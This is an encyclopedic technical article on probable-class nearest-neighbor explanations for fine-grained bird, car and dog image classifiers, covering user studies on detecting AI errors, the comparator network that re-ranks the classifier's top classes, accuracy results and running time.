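# Probable-class nearest-neighbor (PCNN) explanations for fine-grained image classification

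## Why similar examples can mislead people about an AI's answer

Probable-class nearest-neighbor (PCNN) explanations help a person judge whether an image classifier has named a picture correctly. An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Earlier example-based explanations mostly show several training photographs from the classifier's top-ranked class. A PCNN explanation shows one photograph from each of several high-ranking classes, so the viewer also sees the rival answers. Giang Nguyen and Anh Nguyen of Auburn University, Valerie Chen of Carnegie Mellon University and Mohammad Reza Taesiri of the University of Alberta developed the method between 2023 and 2024.

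Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) claim in *PCNN* that the same examples can help both machines and people. A second network can compare the examples with the query image (the picture to be labeled) and correct some of the classifier's errors without retraining the classifier. In the group's user study, people who saw the examples noticed more of the AI's mistakes. The method grew out of the group's earlier work, in which nearest neighbors first seemed to be a better explanation than the popular alternative but later proved to have a weakness.

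### Ranked guesses and nearest neighbors

Fine-grained classification means telling apart classes that look alike. Three standard test sets are CUB-200 (200 bird species), Cars-196 (196 car models) and Dogs-120 (120 dog breeds). The task is hard for machines and for people, few of whom can name 200 bird species.

A classifier gives every class a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. The class with the highest probability is the top-1 label, and its probability serves as a confidence score. Users usually don't see the other classes, although in fine-grained classification the second- or third-ranked class often looks much like the first.

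Before it computes these probabilities, a network turns the image into a long list of numbers, its features. In ResNet-50, a widely used network with 50 layers, the last convolutional stage produces a grid of 7 × 7 positions with 2,048 numbers at each. Averaging over the grid leaves 2,048 numbers for the whole image. If f(Q) stands for the features of the query image and f(G) for those of a training image, the cosine distance between the two is

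D(Q, G) = 1 − f(Q)·f(G) / (‖f(Q)‖ ‖f(G)‖).

The nearest neighbor of a query image is the training image with the smallest distance to it. A k-nearest-neighbor (kNN) classifier predicts the most common class among the k training images closest to the query. Nearest neighbors can also explain another classifier's answer. The user compares the query by eye with the closest training images from the predicted class, here called top-1 examples.

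Researchers test whether such an explanation is useful with an accept/reject task. A participant sees the query image, the AI's label and an explanation, and says whether the label is right. Accepting wrong labels is called over-reliance, and only the score on wrong labels measures it. The overall score can hide this problem. If half the labels are wrong, someone who accepts all of them scores 50% overall, but 100% on the right labels and 0% on the wrong ones.

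### Examples against heatmaps

Around 2020, the usual way to explain an image classifier's prediction was a heatmap (or attribution map), which colors the pixels that mattered most to the prediction. Researchers mostly graded heatmaps by automatic measures, such as how well the colored area overlaps a box a person drew around the object. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested heatmaps on people instead.

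The researchers recruited 320 lay users online and split them between two image datasets, ImageNet (1,000 mostly everyday categories) and Dogs-120. All users saw the query image, the label from a ResNet-34 classifier and its confidence score. One group saw only these. Three groups also saw a heatmap, each using a different method: GradCAM, Extremal Perturbation, or a program that marks the most eye-catching object without using the classifier. A fifth group saw the three nearest neighbors from the predicted class. Each group had at least 30 people, and each person answered 30 questions that counted, plus ten that screened out careless participants. A third of the test images were correctly labeled, a third were ordinary misclassifications, and a third were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered slightly to make the classifier fail.

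On ImageNet, the nearest-neighbor group did best, with a mean accuracy of 76.08%. The heatmap groups scored between 72.06% and 73.85%, and the group without an explanation scored 72.44%. The lead over GradCAM and the eye-catching-object map was statistically significant. In a small test with 11 machine-learning researchers, the six who used nearest neighbors also did better, averaging 76.67% against 68.00% for the five who used GradCAM. The automatic measures of heatmaps correlated only weakly with user accuracy, never above 0.22.

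The result reversed on dogs, where users with nearest neighbors scored 57.20%, significantly below the 61.71% of users with no explanation. Since two thirds of the labels were wrong, a person who answered No every time would have scored about 67%, more than any group did. On unaltered photographs, users with nearest neighbors accepted 79.56% of the right dog labels, up from 75.14% without an explanation, but they also accepted more of the wrong ones, rejecting only 33.01%, down from 41.71%.

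Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to how the neighbors look. When the classifier mistook a bee eater for a lorikeet, the lorikeet photographs showed a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the query lacked, so users could see the error. When it confused a Gordon setter with a mountain dog, the examples showed a breed that a lay user could hardly tell from the correct one.

Users can score well overall even if they are poor at detecting errors. In the same study, users shown nearest neighbors scored 82.88% on dogs after the researchers reweighted the unaltered photographs to match how often each kind occurs in the full dataset. This was higher than the score of every other group and of a rule that simply accepts confident labels (81.14%). But the classifier labels about 71% of the dog photographs correctly and with high confidence, and accepting labels readily raises a user's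 score on those photographs. Users with neighbors accepted 97.46% of those labels, while users without an explanation accepted 86.67%.

### Matching images patch by patch

A whole photograph also doesn't show users which part to compare. Giang Nguyen, in *About my research*, draws on the way people compare two objects, feature by feature. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, built two classifiers that work this way, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr. Both first use a kNN search to shortlist the 50 training images closest to the query. They then divide each image into 49 patches and re-rank the shortlist by the five best-matching pairs of patches, which each classifier finds differently. The answer is the most common class among the top 20 images.

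EMD-Corr measures the distance d_ij between every patch i of the query and every patch j of the training image, 2,401 pairs in all. It then computes an Earth Mover's Distance. This treats the patches of each image as piles of earth, with larger piles for patches that resemble the other image as a whole, and looks for the cheapest way to move one set of piles onto the other. If f_ij is the amount that goes from patch i to patch j, the program chooses the flows that minimize

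Σ_i Σ_j d_ij f_ij, with every f_ij ≥ 0 and all flows summing to 1.

It keeps the five pairs with the largest flows and sums d_ij f_ij over them. The smaller the sum, the higher the training image moves in the ranking.

CHM-Corr reverses the order by first using a separate network, trained to find matching points in two pictures, to pair each of the query's 49 patches with one in the training image. It then discards query patches of low importance, measures the cosine similarity of the remaining pairs, and sums the five highest values.

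The five pairs also serve as the explanation. Users see up to five training images from the predicted class, with colored boxes that link each patch of the query to its partner. Nguyen and colleagues chose five pairs because, in preliminary trials, nine or more made the picture too crowded to read and three gave users too little information.

The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent. All four classifiers share the same ResNet-50 features.

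| Test set | ResNet-50 | kNN | EMD-Corr | CHM-Corr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.13 | 74.77 | 74.93 | 74.40 |
| CUB-200 | 85.83 | 85.46 | 84.98 | 83.27 |
| ImageNet-R (artworks, cartoons) | 36.17 | 36.18 | 37.75 | 37.62 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 24.09 | 24.72 | 25.36 | 25.61 |
| DAmageNet (adversarial noise) | 5.93 | 7.59 | 8.16 | 8.10 |
| Adversarial Patch (a misleading sticker) | 55.04 | 59.30 | 59.43 | 59.86 |

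The patch-based classifiers beat ResNet-50 by one to five points on unusual images but do slightly worse on ordinary ones. The kNN classifier labeled an ibex against a cloudy blue sky as a parachute because it compared whole images and matched the sky, while CHM-Corr matched parts of the animal and got it right. However, patches contribute little to the largest gain, which is on the sticker images, where plain kNN already reaches 59.30%. Patch matching is also slow. For 1,000 bird images, ResNet-50 needs about nine seconds, whereas the re-ranking step takes about 32 minutes in EMD-Corr and almost two hours in CHM-Corr.

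### Fewer wrong labels accepted, at a price

The case for patches therefore rests more on tests with people than on machine accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues ran accept/reject tests on ImageNet and CUB-200 with about 60 users per method and dataset, 709 in total. They paid participants $13.50 an hour and admitted only those who answered every screening question correctly. Each person judged 30 images. For every method, the researchers sampled 300 images with right labels and 300 with wrong ones. Before each bird question, users saw six representative photographs of the predicted species.

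Two of the six groups saw the neighbors that EMD-Corr or CHM-Corr had selected, but without the boxes.

| What users saw | Accuracy, ImageNet (%) | Accuracy, CUB-200 (%) | Share of all bird labels accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 label, no examples | 81.56 | 65.50 | 74.28 |
| kNN neighbors | 75.76 | 64.75 | 81.53 |
| EMD-Corr neighbors, no boxes | 77.72 | 64.12 | 78.76 |
| CHM-Corr neighbors, no boxes | 77.56 | 65.72 | 76.94 |
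| EMD-Corr with boxes | 78.87 | 67.64 | 67.30 |
| CHM-Corr with boxes | 77.23 | 69.72 | 66.27 |

On ImageNet, the users without examples did best, but the groups are hard to compare because each classifier makes different mistakes and its users judged a different set of images. A fairer comparison is between groups that judged the same classifier with and without boxes. The boxes made no significant difference on ImageNet, but on birds they added a significant gain of about four points for both EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr.

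On the bird images, users shown kNN neighbors and users shown no examples scored almost the same, at 64.75% and 65.50%. Users without examples rejected 41.22% of the wrong labels. Users with kNN neighbors rejected only 33.22%, but made up for it by accepting nearly all the right ones. CHM-Corr users rejected 53.45% of the wrong labels, but they accepted only 85.99% of the right ones, compared with 89.87% for users without examples.

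In practice nobody would ask a person to check every image. Nguyen and colleagues therefore used the same answers to estimate what happens if the AI decides whenever its confidence reaches a threshold and a person decides the rest. If the AI handles a share X of the images, then

team accuracy = X × AI accuracy + (1 − X) × human accuracy.

Accuracy here means judging correctly whether the AI's label is right. On ImageNet, the human-AI team averaged 87.94%, 2.11 points above the AI alone (85.83%). On birds, the average gain was a negligible 0.02 points, ranging from a gain of 0.77 with CHM-Corr to a loss of 0.74 with kNN neighbors. The uncertain bird images left to people are the ones they find hardest, and kNN users judged only 50.85% of these correctly, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

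Similar examples can also mislead people with expertise in machine learning. Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024), in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always…*, gave CHM-Corr's bird explanations to 18 people with a background in the field, most of them graduate students. The participants rejected 60.13% of the wrong labels, and 59.39% when they could also choose which patches the classifier used and watch its answer change.

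### The species missing from the explanation

Photographs of the wrong bird can make people more trusting because the search picks the members of the predicted class that most resemble the query, whether or not that class is correct. A user looking for differences therefore sees the examples least likely to show any. Nguyen and colleagues found that the kNN examples behind such errors were also less varied than those of EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr. In one case, both kNN and CHM-Corr misclassified a *Sayornis*, a kind of phoebe, as an Olive-sided Flycatcher. All four people who saw the kNN examples accepted the label, while all three who saw CHM-Corr's rejected it.

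Independent evidence supports this conclusion. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) showed 98 people handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script they were unlikely to know. Half saw three examples close to the query, and the other half saw three examples typical of the predicted class. On a five-point scale of correctness, participants rated wrong labels 2.83 on average with close examples and 2.49 with typical ones, while their ratings of right labels hardly differed (4.35 and 4.33). The effect is modest, but it suggests that closeness to the query itself helps to hide an error.

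In a 2022 study, users who saw kNN examples from the predicted class accepted 66.78% of wrong bird labels, compared with 58.78% for users who saw no examples. When they introduce PCNN, Nguyen and colleagues give the acceptance rate for wrong labels as 81.5%, but that is the share of all bird labels, right and wrong, that the kNN users accepted.

The Caspian Tern and the Elegant Tern are both pale seabirds with a black cap and an orange to red bill. If the classifier labels an Elegant Tern as a Caspian Tern and supports this with five photographs of Caspian Terns, the photographs look right, and a user who has never heard of the Elegant Tern has no reason to look for a thinner bill. In the 2022 study, 13 kNN users accepted this mistake. More photographs of Caspian Terns would not have helped them, but one of an Elegant Tern might have. PCNN also shows five photographs, but each comes from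 a different one of the classifier's five most probable classes, so the true species appears beside the wrong one whenever the classifier ranks it among those five.

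## How PCNN finds, compares and re-ranks

The whole explanation a person sees is five photographs, and PCNN uses a similar set to check the classifier's answer. Nguyen and colleagues leave the trained classifier C unchanged because its owner may not be able to retrain it easily. A second network, the comparator S, gives each photograph a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to show the same class as the query. Multiplying these scores by C's probabilities gives a new ranking, and the top-ranked class becomes the answer.

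### From C's ranking to a new one

Let C_k(x) be the probability that C gives to class k for the query image x. The system keeps the K classes with the highest probabilities. Within each of them it finds the training image with the smallest L2 distance to the query, which is the ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of features:

L2(x, g) = √ Σ_i (f_i(x) − f_i(g))².

Here f(x) is C's averaged features, the same kind that the kNN classifier uses. But kNN ranks all training images together, so most of the top matches can come from one class and a close rival may have none. PCNN searches each shortlisted class separately and takes only the best-matching photograph from each.

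If nn_k is the photograph from class k, the final score of that class is

score_k = C_k(x) × S(x, nn_k).

Nguyen and colleagues tried K = 1, 3, 5 and 10 and found 10 best for the machine. With K = 1 the label can't change, since there is nothing to reorder. They chose K = 5 for people because ten photographs would be hard to take in.

A photograph of an Elegant Tern that C labels as a Caspian Tern shows how a label can change. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues give the scores for it in their 2025 conference slides for *Probable-class Nearest-neighbor Explanations Improve AI & Human Accuracy*.

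| Class | Probability from C | Score from S | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspian Tern | 64% | 0.33 | 21% |
| Elegant Tern | 31% | 0.99 | 31% |
| Least Tern | 2% | 0.02 | 0% |
| Forster's Tern | 1% | 0.00 | 0% |
| Arctic Tern | 1% | 0.00 | 0% |

The Elegant Tern, the correct class, moves to first place. The products no longer add up to 100%, but this doesn't matter because PCNN uses only their order.

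A class overtakes the leader when its advantage in S's scores is proportionally larger than its disadvantage in C's probabilities. C assigns the Caspian Tern about twice the probability of the Elegant Tern (64% to 31%), but S scores the Elegant Tern three times as high (0.99 to 0.33). If S had given the Caspian Tern 0.50 instead of 0.33, the product of its probability and score would have been 32%, and the wrong label would have stayed.

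A label to which C gives a high probability can still drop in rank if S scores it close to zero. C labeled one photograph of a Ferrari FF as an Aston Martin with a probability of 89% and gave the Ferrari only 5%. S scored the Aston Martin 0.00 and the Ferrari 0.99, so the Ferrari ranked first. The right class can also move up from third place. For a photograph of a Lazuli Bunting, C put the Indigo Bunting first (57%), the Blue Grosbeak second (24%) and the Lazuli Bunting third (16%). S scored them 0.00, 0.36 and 0.98, in that order. Multiplying C's probabilities by S's scores puts the Lazuli Bunting first with about 16%, ahead of the grosbeak with about 9%.

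Nguyen and colleagues took the multiplication from the "product of experts", a method Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 1999, in which an answer gets a high combined score only if every model scores it well. They follow the method loosely. Hinton's method trains its experts together on one task, whereas C sorts images into 200 classes and S compares two images. It also requires the experts to be independent, but C's ranking determines which photographs S compares.

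### How far reordering can go

S can only reorder the classes on C's shortlist, so it cannot correct the answer for an image whose true class is not on the list. On CUB-200, the true species is among C's ten most probable classes for 98.64% of test images, so that is the highest accuracy re-ranking can reach. The limit is 99.38% on Cars-196 and 99.49% on Dogs-120.

These figures look better than they are because they include the images that C labels correctly without help, about 86% of the total. Among the images C gets wrong, the true species is in its top ten for about 90% and in its top five for about 82%. A person who sees five photographs based on C's ranking would therefore find no example of the true species in almost one in five of C's errors.

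C × S labels 88.59% of the bird images correctly, and few of its errors are due to this ceiling. In nearly nine out of ten errors, the true species was on the shortlist but wasn't ranked first, so better scores from S could still correct many of them.

### Inside the comparator

S first runs both photographs through the same convolutional layers as C, producing a 7 × 7 grid for each. It keeps the grid's 49 positions separate, whereas the search averages over them. In front of these positions, it adds the class token, an extra list of 2,048 numbers that gathers information about the whole image. It also adds learned numbers that mark where each position lies in the grid.

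Attention layers then process the two sequences. In self-attention, the network updates each position with a weighted mix of information from the other positions in the same photograph, and the weights depend on what those positions contain. The numbers for a tern's bill can therefore also reflect its cap or wings.

Cross-attention carries information from one photograph to the other. Nguyen and colleagues adapted it from CrossViT, an image classifier whose two branches split the same image into patches of different sizes. According to the survey *Vision Transformers* (2022), CrossViT combines its branches by inserting the class token of one into the other. In S, each branch processes a different photograph, so the class tokens of the query and the training photograph each take in information from the other photograph. The bird version of S runs twice through a block of four self-attention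 layers followed by four cross-attention layers.

Finally, S joins the two class tokens and passes them through a four-layer network that narrows to 512 numbers, then 32, then 2, and ends with a single number o. A sigmoid function turns this into a score between 0 and 1:

S(x, nn) = 1 / (1 + e^(−o)).

When o is 0, the score is 0.5. The Elegant Tern's score of 0.99 corresponds to an o of about 4.6, and the Caspian Tern's score of 0.33 to an o of about −0.7.

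### Training on look-alikes

S learns from pairs of training photographs, each with a label y that is 1 if both show the same class and 0 if they don't. The choice of pairs matters because two birds picked at random usually look so different that a network can tell them apart by color or shape alone, without learning finer details such as bill thickness.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore use C to choose the difficult cases. For a training photograph of an Elegant Tern, they take the ten nearest photographs of other Elegant Terns as same-class pairs. For different-class pairs, they take the nearest photograph from each of the ten species to which C assigns the highest probability, skipping the Elegant Tern if it is among them. This gives nine different-class pairs, or ten if the Elegant Tern is not in the top ten. C classifies almost all of its training images correctly. The 5,994 training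 photographs of birds yielded 113,886 pairs, exactly 19 per photograph, so the true species must have been in the top ten every time.

Training adjusts S to minimize the binary cross-entropy over a batch of B pairs:

L = −(1/B) Σ_i [ y_i log s_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − s_i) ],

where s_i is S's score for pair i. For a same-class pair, a score of 0.99 adds only 0.01 to the sum, while a score of 0.33 adds 1.11. For a different-class pair the penalty grows as the score approaches 1.

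Training changes both the convolutional layers inside S and the layers on top of them. C stays frozen, so S ends up with its own version of the features. Since the datasets are small, Nguyen and colleagues also randomly altered the training images with TrivialAugment, a standard tool. Without it, S did better on the training pairs but worse on new ones (93.12% correct on birds, against 94.44% with it).

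The researchers built the test pairs the same way, half from the same class and half from look-alike classes. With a threshold of 0.5, S correctly classified 94.44% of the bird pairs, 95.02% of the car pairs and 92.05% of the dog pairs. It always matched an image with itself, and it matched a bird with a randomly chosen photograph only 0.71% of the time.

S's errors resemble those a person might make. It gave high scores to a Swainson's Warbler paired with a Carolina Wren and to a Black Tern paired with a Least Tern. It gave low scores to some same-class pairs that differed in lighting or angle. Some of its apparent errors on cars were errors in the dataset, which contained identical photographs under two labels.

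Nguyen and colleagues also measured S's confidence when it accepts or rejects C's top label for a bird. Its confidence averaged 99.08% when it correctly accepted the label and 91.85% when it wrongly accepted it. For rejections, the averages were 93.50% when S was right and 87.09% when it was wrong. The researchers cite the gap between right and wrong decisions as a reason to multiply C's probability by S's score instead of using a yes-or-no decision. But the gap is narrow, and a wrong label that keeps 92% of its original probability will usually still rank first.

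### Which parts do the work

Training the comparator on hard pairs accounts for most of the gain on birds. C alone scores 85.83%, and C × S scores 88.59%, a gain of 2.76 points. When Nguyen and colleagues drew the different-class training photographs from random species instead of probable ones, C × S scored 86.55%, a gain of only 0.72 points over C.

S also became more accurate as the sampling included more probable classes, though it gained little beyond ten. It classified 87.49% of the test pairs correctly with three classes, 92.94% with five, 94.44% with ten and 94.62% with fifteen. More classes also mean more training pairs, and the test doesn't separate the two effects.

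To see what each part of S contributes, the researchers removed C's probabilities from the final score and re-ranked the top ten classes by similarity alone, a variant called C → S. They then replaced S with simpler ways of comparing two images.

| How the system compares the images | Accuracy on CUB-200 (%) |
|---|---|
| No re-ranking (C alone) | 85.83 |
| Earth Mover's Distance between patches | 54.83 |
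| Cosine similarity | 60.20 |
| Four-layer network on frozen features | 83.76 |
| Four-layer network on fine-tuned features | 87.31 |
| Full S, with attention layers added | 87.72 |

The largest gain, more than 23 points, comes from training a comparator at all. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that C's features, although good enough to classify most birds, don't separate the most probable species from one another. Results for other networks in *LocaLeJEPA* (2026), which presents a method for learning image features without labels, are consistent with this. Among the nearest training images to ImageNet pictures, fewer came from the right class for look-alike categories such as dog breeds than for distinctive ones such as zebras or daisies.

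Still, 60.20% is surprisingly low, because a kNN classifier with the same cosine similarity and the same kind of features reaches 85.46%. The likely reason is that kNN takes a vote among 20 images. The right class can win even if most of the 20 belong to other classes, as long as those are spread over several species. C → S uses a single photograph for each class, so one misleading match is enough to give the wrong answer. Cosine similarity can therefore help tell birds apart, but it is unreliable for choosing between single photographs.

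Nguyen and colleagues give two conflicting explanations for the next gain in accuracy, 3.55 points from 83.76% to 87.31%. In the main text, they credit the attention layers. In the appendix, where they describe the experiments one by one, they credit fine-tuning the convolutional layers and attribute only the last 0.41 points, from 87.31% to 87.72%, to attention. The appendix is more likely to be right, because it accounts for every figure in the sequence, including the 87.72% they report elsewhere for the full S. A separate test also shows that fine-tuning matters. With the attention layers in place, S judged 94.44% of the pairs correctly when the convolutional layers were fine-tuned and 91.94% when they were frozen.

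On this reading, attention is the most elaborate part of S but contributes the least. Three training runs of the complete C × S system that differed only in their random starting values ranged from 88.42% to 88.82%, a spread about as large as the whole contribution of attention. A simpler version could probably omit the attention layers and lose little accuracy on birds.

The trained comparator, S, does almost as well with one photograph per class as with two or three. Averaging S's scores over the nearest photographs of each bird species raised the accuracy of C × S from 88.59% with one photograph to 88.75% with two and 88.83% with three, but required two or three times as many comparisons. Nguyen and colleagues decided the gain wasn't worth the extra time.

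### What changed from the 2022 classifiers

Like EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, the patch-matching classifiers from the group's 2022 work, PCNN makes a shortlist and then re-ranks it after a closer comparison. Nguyen and colleagues' 2022 systems shortlist training images, whereas PCNN shortlists labels. PCNN can therefore start from a strong classifier's ranking, while the older systems depend on kNN, which is often less accurate.

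PCNN also compares images differently from EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, which score pairs of patches by a fixed formula that doesn't adapt to birds or cars. S has learned from tens of thousands of look-alike pairs what separates one species from another, and it gives a single score for two whole images. It uses the 49 grid positions internally but doesn't produce a list of matching patches. PCNN therefore lacks the colored boxes of the 2022 systems, but it shows the rival species, which they don't.

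Other species-recognition systems also use example photographs to adjust a first ranking, but without a network trained to compare pairs. *Neural Catalog* (2025) describes a system that retrieves passages of text about candidate species and re-ranks the passages partly by how closely the query resembles up to three photographs of each species. It measures the resemblance with DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, and adds the result to the passage's original score. A poor visual match therefore lowers a candidate's score but can't cancel it the way a near-zero score from S does. *Multi-Scale ViT Inference with Habitat-Fit Priors and kNN Retrieval* (2026) describes a plant-identification system that combines a classifier's predictions with a weighted vote among the 20 nearest training images. Its features are trained so that photographs of the same species lie close together, but the system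 compares them by cosine similarity and never processes two photographs jointly.

An advantage of PCNN explanations is that the photographs shown to the user are also used to make the decision. The user sees the same Elegant Tern image that S compared with the query, and the scores show why the label changed. But Nguyen and colleagues concede that this explains only the re-ranking. It doesn't explain why C initially gave the Caspian Tern 64% and the Elegant Tern 31%. The user also can't tell from a score of 0.33 whether the bill, the cap or just the light in the photograph made the match poor.

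## How much the method improves the classifier

PCNN removes about a fifth of a good classifier's errors on birds, but far fewer on dogs. It takes several times as long to run as the classifier alone. An earlier version used a simpler rule and was nearly as accurate.

### The first version and its human partners

In *AdvisingNets*, Nguyen, Chen and Nguyen (2023) ranked the ten most probable classes from the ResNet-50 classifier C by S's scores alone. This variant, now called C → S, labeled 88.00% of the CUB-200 test images correctly, against 85.83% for C. On Cars-196 it reached 90.37%, against 89.73% for C.

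The researchers also gave S the accept/reject task, which is to judge whether C's label for an image is correct. S judged 90.63% of 4,794 bird images correctly. Accepting every label would score 85.83%, and accepting only labels whose confidence exceeded a tuned threshold scored 87.40%.

Nguyen and colleagues then split the work between AI and people as in the group's 2022 study, but had S judge the labels above a 90% confidence threshold. They reused the human judgments from that study. The human-AI team scored 90.65%, which is about one more correct image out of 4,794 than S alone. They concluded that with an AI this capable, "human intervention may not be required" in the final decision.

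That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The people in the test saw only kNN examples from the predicted class, so the test doesn't show what they could add with better examples. The paper also reports that S scores almost 26 points higher than people working alone (64.75%), but the two scores come from different mixes of images. Half the labels in the human study were wrong, compared with about 14% of C's labels on the full test set. The users accepted about 96% of the right labels and rejected 33% of the wrong ones. At those rates they would score about 87% on the full test set, three or four points below S.

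### Results for ten classifiers

Nguyen and colleagues published the final version, C × S, in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024. They tested it on ten ResNet classifiers with 18, 34 or 50 layers and trained a comparator for each. The table shows the best ResNet-50 for each test set.

| Test set | C alone (%) | C × S (%) | Gain (points) | Net share of C's errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
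| CUB-200 | 85.83 | 88.59 | 2.76 | 19% |
| Cars-196 | 89.73 | 91.06 | 1.33 | 13% |
| Dogs-120 | 85.82 | 86.31 | 0.49 | 3% |

On dogs, the method correctly classifies about 42 more of the 8,580 test images. This gain is probably not due to chance in training, since three runs with different random starting values differed by only 0.06 points, but few users would notice it.

Weak bird classifiers gained much more, about 11 to 12 points. These were ResNets pretrained on ImageNet, and they had many more errors to fix because they labeled only 60% to 63% of the birds correctly. The strong ResNet-50 was pretrained on iNaturalist, a large collection of wildlife photographs. Before re-ranking, it scored 85.83%, while the ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet scored 62.98%. Someone who can still choose the classifier would therefore gain far more from better pretraining than from PCNN.

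Multiplying the scores is safer than relying on S alone. C → S lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on dogs from 78.75% to 75.34%, while C × S improved every classifier in this test. Nguyen and colleagues found that the product was more accurate than S alone by an average of 3.27 points on birds, 2.06 on cars and 3.32 on dogs.

C → S is fragile because it ignores the probabilities C assigned to the candidate classes. Suppose C gives the right breed 90% and a rival 1%. Under C → S, the rival wins if S scores it 0.95 and the right breed 0.94. Under C × S, the rival wins only if its S score is more than 90 times as high. Each image has ten candidates, so S could overrate any of nine wrong classes, but multiplying by C's probabilities keeps most of those errors from changing the prediction.

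### Using the comparator with another classifier

A comparator would be more useful if it also worked with classifiers it wasn't trained with. Nguyen and colleagues took the S trained with the strong bird classifier and paired it with five others: the three weak ResNets; ViT-B/16, a network built from attention layers; and NTS-Net, a 2018 network designed for fine-grained classification.

| Classifier | C alone (%) | C → S (%) | C × S (%) |
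|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, iNaturalist (used to train S) | 85.83 | 87.73 | 88.42 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 60.22 | 84.38 | 83.60 |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | 62.81 | 84.74 | 83.83 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 62.98 | 84.52 | 83.62 |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.40 | 87.66 | 88.45 |
| NTS-Net | 87.04 | 87.94 | 87.14 |

Most of ResNet-18's rise from 60.22% to 83.60% comes from features it never had. The comparator S is built on the strong classifier's layers, so it adds features learned from iNaturalist. The weak ResNets gained only about half as much with comparators built on their own features. Even with S, ResNet-18 is less accurate than the strong classifier alone, which reaches 85.83%, so anyone who has both S and that classifier would do better without ResNet-18.

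For the same reason, C → S beats the product for all three weak ResNets. Their probabilities are often wrong, so multiplying S's more accurate scores by them makes the results worse. The best rule therefore depends on how accurate C is compared with S, which a user would have to check on labeled images.

NTS-Net is the most accurate of the six classifiers, but the product raises its accuracy by only 0.10 points, or about six images, while S alone adds 0.90. The 2023 paper reports a similar gain for S alone, from 87.43% to 88.44%. The product may help so little because NTS-Net is overconfident. If it gives its first choice nearly all the probability even when that choice is wrong, multiplying by S can rarely change the ranking. Nguyen and colleagues don't test this.

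The ViT result is the most encouraging. Paired with S, the ViT reaches 88.45%, well above both the ViT alone and the ResNet-50 that S came from, so the ViT and S must be correcting each other's errors.

### The missing comparison with an ordinary ensemble

An ensemble, which averages the probabilities of separately trained networks, often raises accuracy without any example photographs. C × S also runs two trained networks, so it might gain accuracy for the same reason. Nguyen and colleagues don't include an ordinary two-classifier ensemble among their baselines, so their results can't separate the benefit of comparing photographs from the benefit of adding a second network.

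On birds, C → S, which uses S alone to choose among the ten shortlisted species, scores 87.72%, 1.89 points higher than C. S is therefore better than C at this choice, and the gain doesn't depend on combining two sets of scores. Multiplying by C's probabilities adds another 0.87 points, which an ensemble might also have produced. The case for comparison is weaker on dogs, where the ResNet-18's comparator chooses less accurately than the classifier, but the combination still beats the classifier. Ensembles often behave this way, because even a weaker model can help if it makes different errors.

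### Other explainable classifiers

Nguyen and colleagues compare PCNN mainly with prototype-based models. These learn typical image patches for each class, such as a striped wing, and classify a photograph by how well its parts match them. The same matches explain the decision. For each test set, all the models in the table use a ResNet-50 with the same pretraining.

| Classifier | CUB-200 (%) | Cars-196 (%) | Dogs-120 (%) |
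|---|---|---|---|
| kNN with cosine similarity | 85.46 | 87.48 | 85.56 |
| kNN with S's scores | 86.88 | 88.90 | 82.33 |
| EMD-Corr (2022) | 84.98 | 87.40 | 85.57 |
| CHM-Corr (2022) | 83.27 | 85.03 | 85.59 |
| Best prototype-based model listed | 87.00 | 90.20 | 85.40 |
| C × S | 88.59 | 91.06 | 86.31 |

C × S scores highest in every column, beating the best prototype-based model by about one and a half points on birds and a little under one on cars and dogs. Much of that lead comes from C itself, the plain ResNet-50, which already scores 89.73% on cars and 85.82% on dogs, level with or above nearly all the explainable models. Unlike C, prototype-based models are restricted in how they reach a decision so that people can follow it.

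The second row shows the results of using S as a general measure of similarity across all classes. S improves kNN accuracy on birds and cars but lowers it by more than three points on dogs, where S alone also lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy. The dog comparator seems to work poorly by itself and to be useful only as a correction to C.

Nguyen and colleagues claim "state-of-the-art" accuracy among prototype-based classifiers. Ordinary classifiers were already more accurate in 2024. *Learning Fine-Grained Visual Classification with Text as Privileged Information via Multimodal Distillation* (Venkataramanan, Ickler and Denzler, 2026) lists Cross-X, a ResNet-50 model from 2019, at 88.7% on birds and 88.9% on dogs, and TransFG, a transformer from 2022, at 91.7% and 92.3%.

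Even the narrower claim is uncertain for cars. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) lists TesNet, a prototype-based model from 2021, at 92.6%, higher than C × S. The PCNN paper includes TesNet for birds and dogs but not for cars. The two papers may use different set-ups, since they report different accuracies for TesNet on birds (84.6% and 86.5%).

### Running time

On one V100 graphics processor, ResNet-50 takes 8.81 seconds to classify 1,000 bird images, and C × S takes 64.55 seconds, about seven times as long. Most of the extra time comes from running S ten times per image. ProtoPNet, a prototype-based model, takes 9.78 seconds. PCNN is slower than ProtoPNet but about 30 times as fast as EMD-Corr and 100 times as fast as CHM-Corr.

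Many of the comparisons are unnecessary. C often gives classes near the bottom of its top ten a probability below 1%, and such a class almost never ends up first. When Nguyen and colleagues skipped every class below 1%, the number of comparisons fell from ten per image to about two and a half. The time fell to 28.95 seconds, while accuracy fell only from 88.59% to 88.51%, so this version of the system is better for most purposes.

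PCNN also has to keep training photographs on hand, but it doesn't need the full set. With a random third of them, accuracy on birds fell by 0.24 percentage points and the run took 10% less time. On dogs, the run took a quarter less time and accuracy didn't fall.

The method avoids retraining C but requires training S, which for birds takes 100 passes over the training pairs, or about 11 million comparisons. Nguyen and colleagues used two A100 graphics processors. The method therefore makes most sense when C can't be retrained, for example because another company owns it. For an owner of C who has the data and hardware to train S, fine-tuning a better classifier may be simpler.

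### Where the numbers stand in 2026

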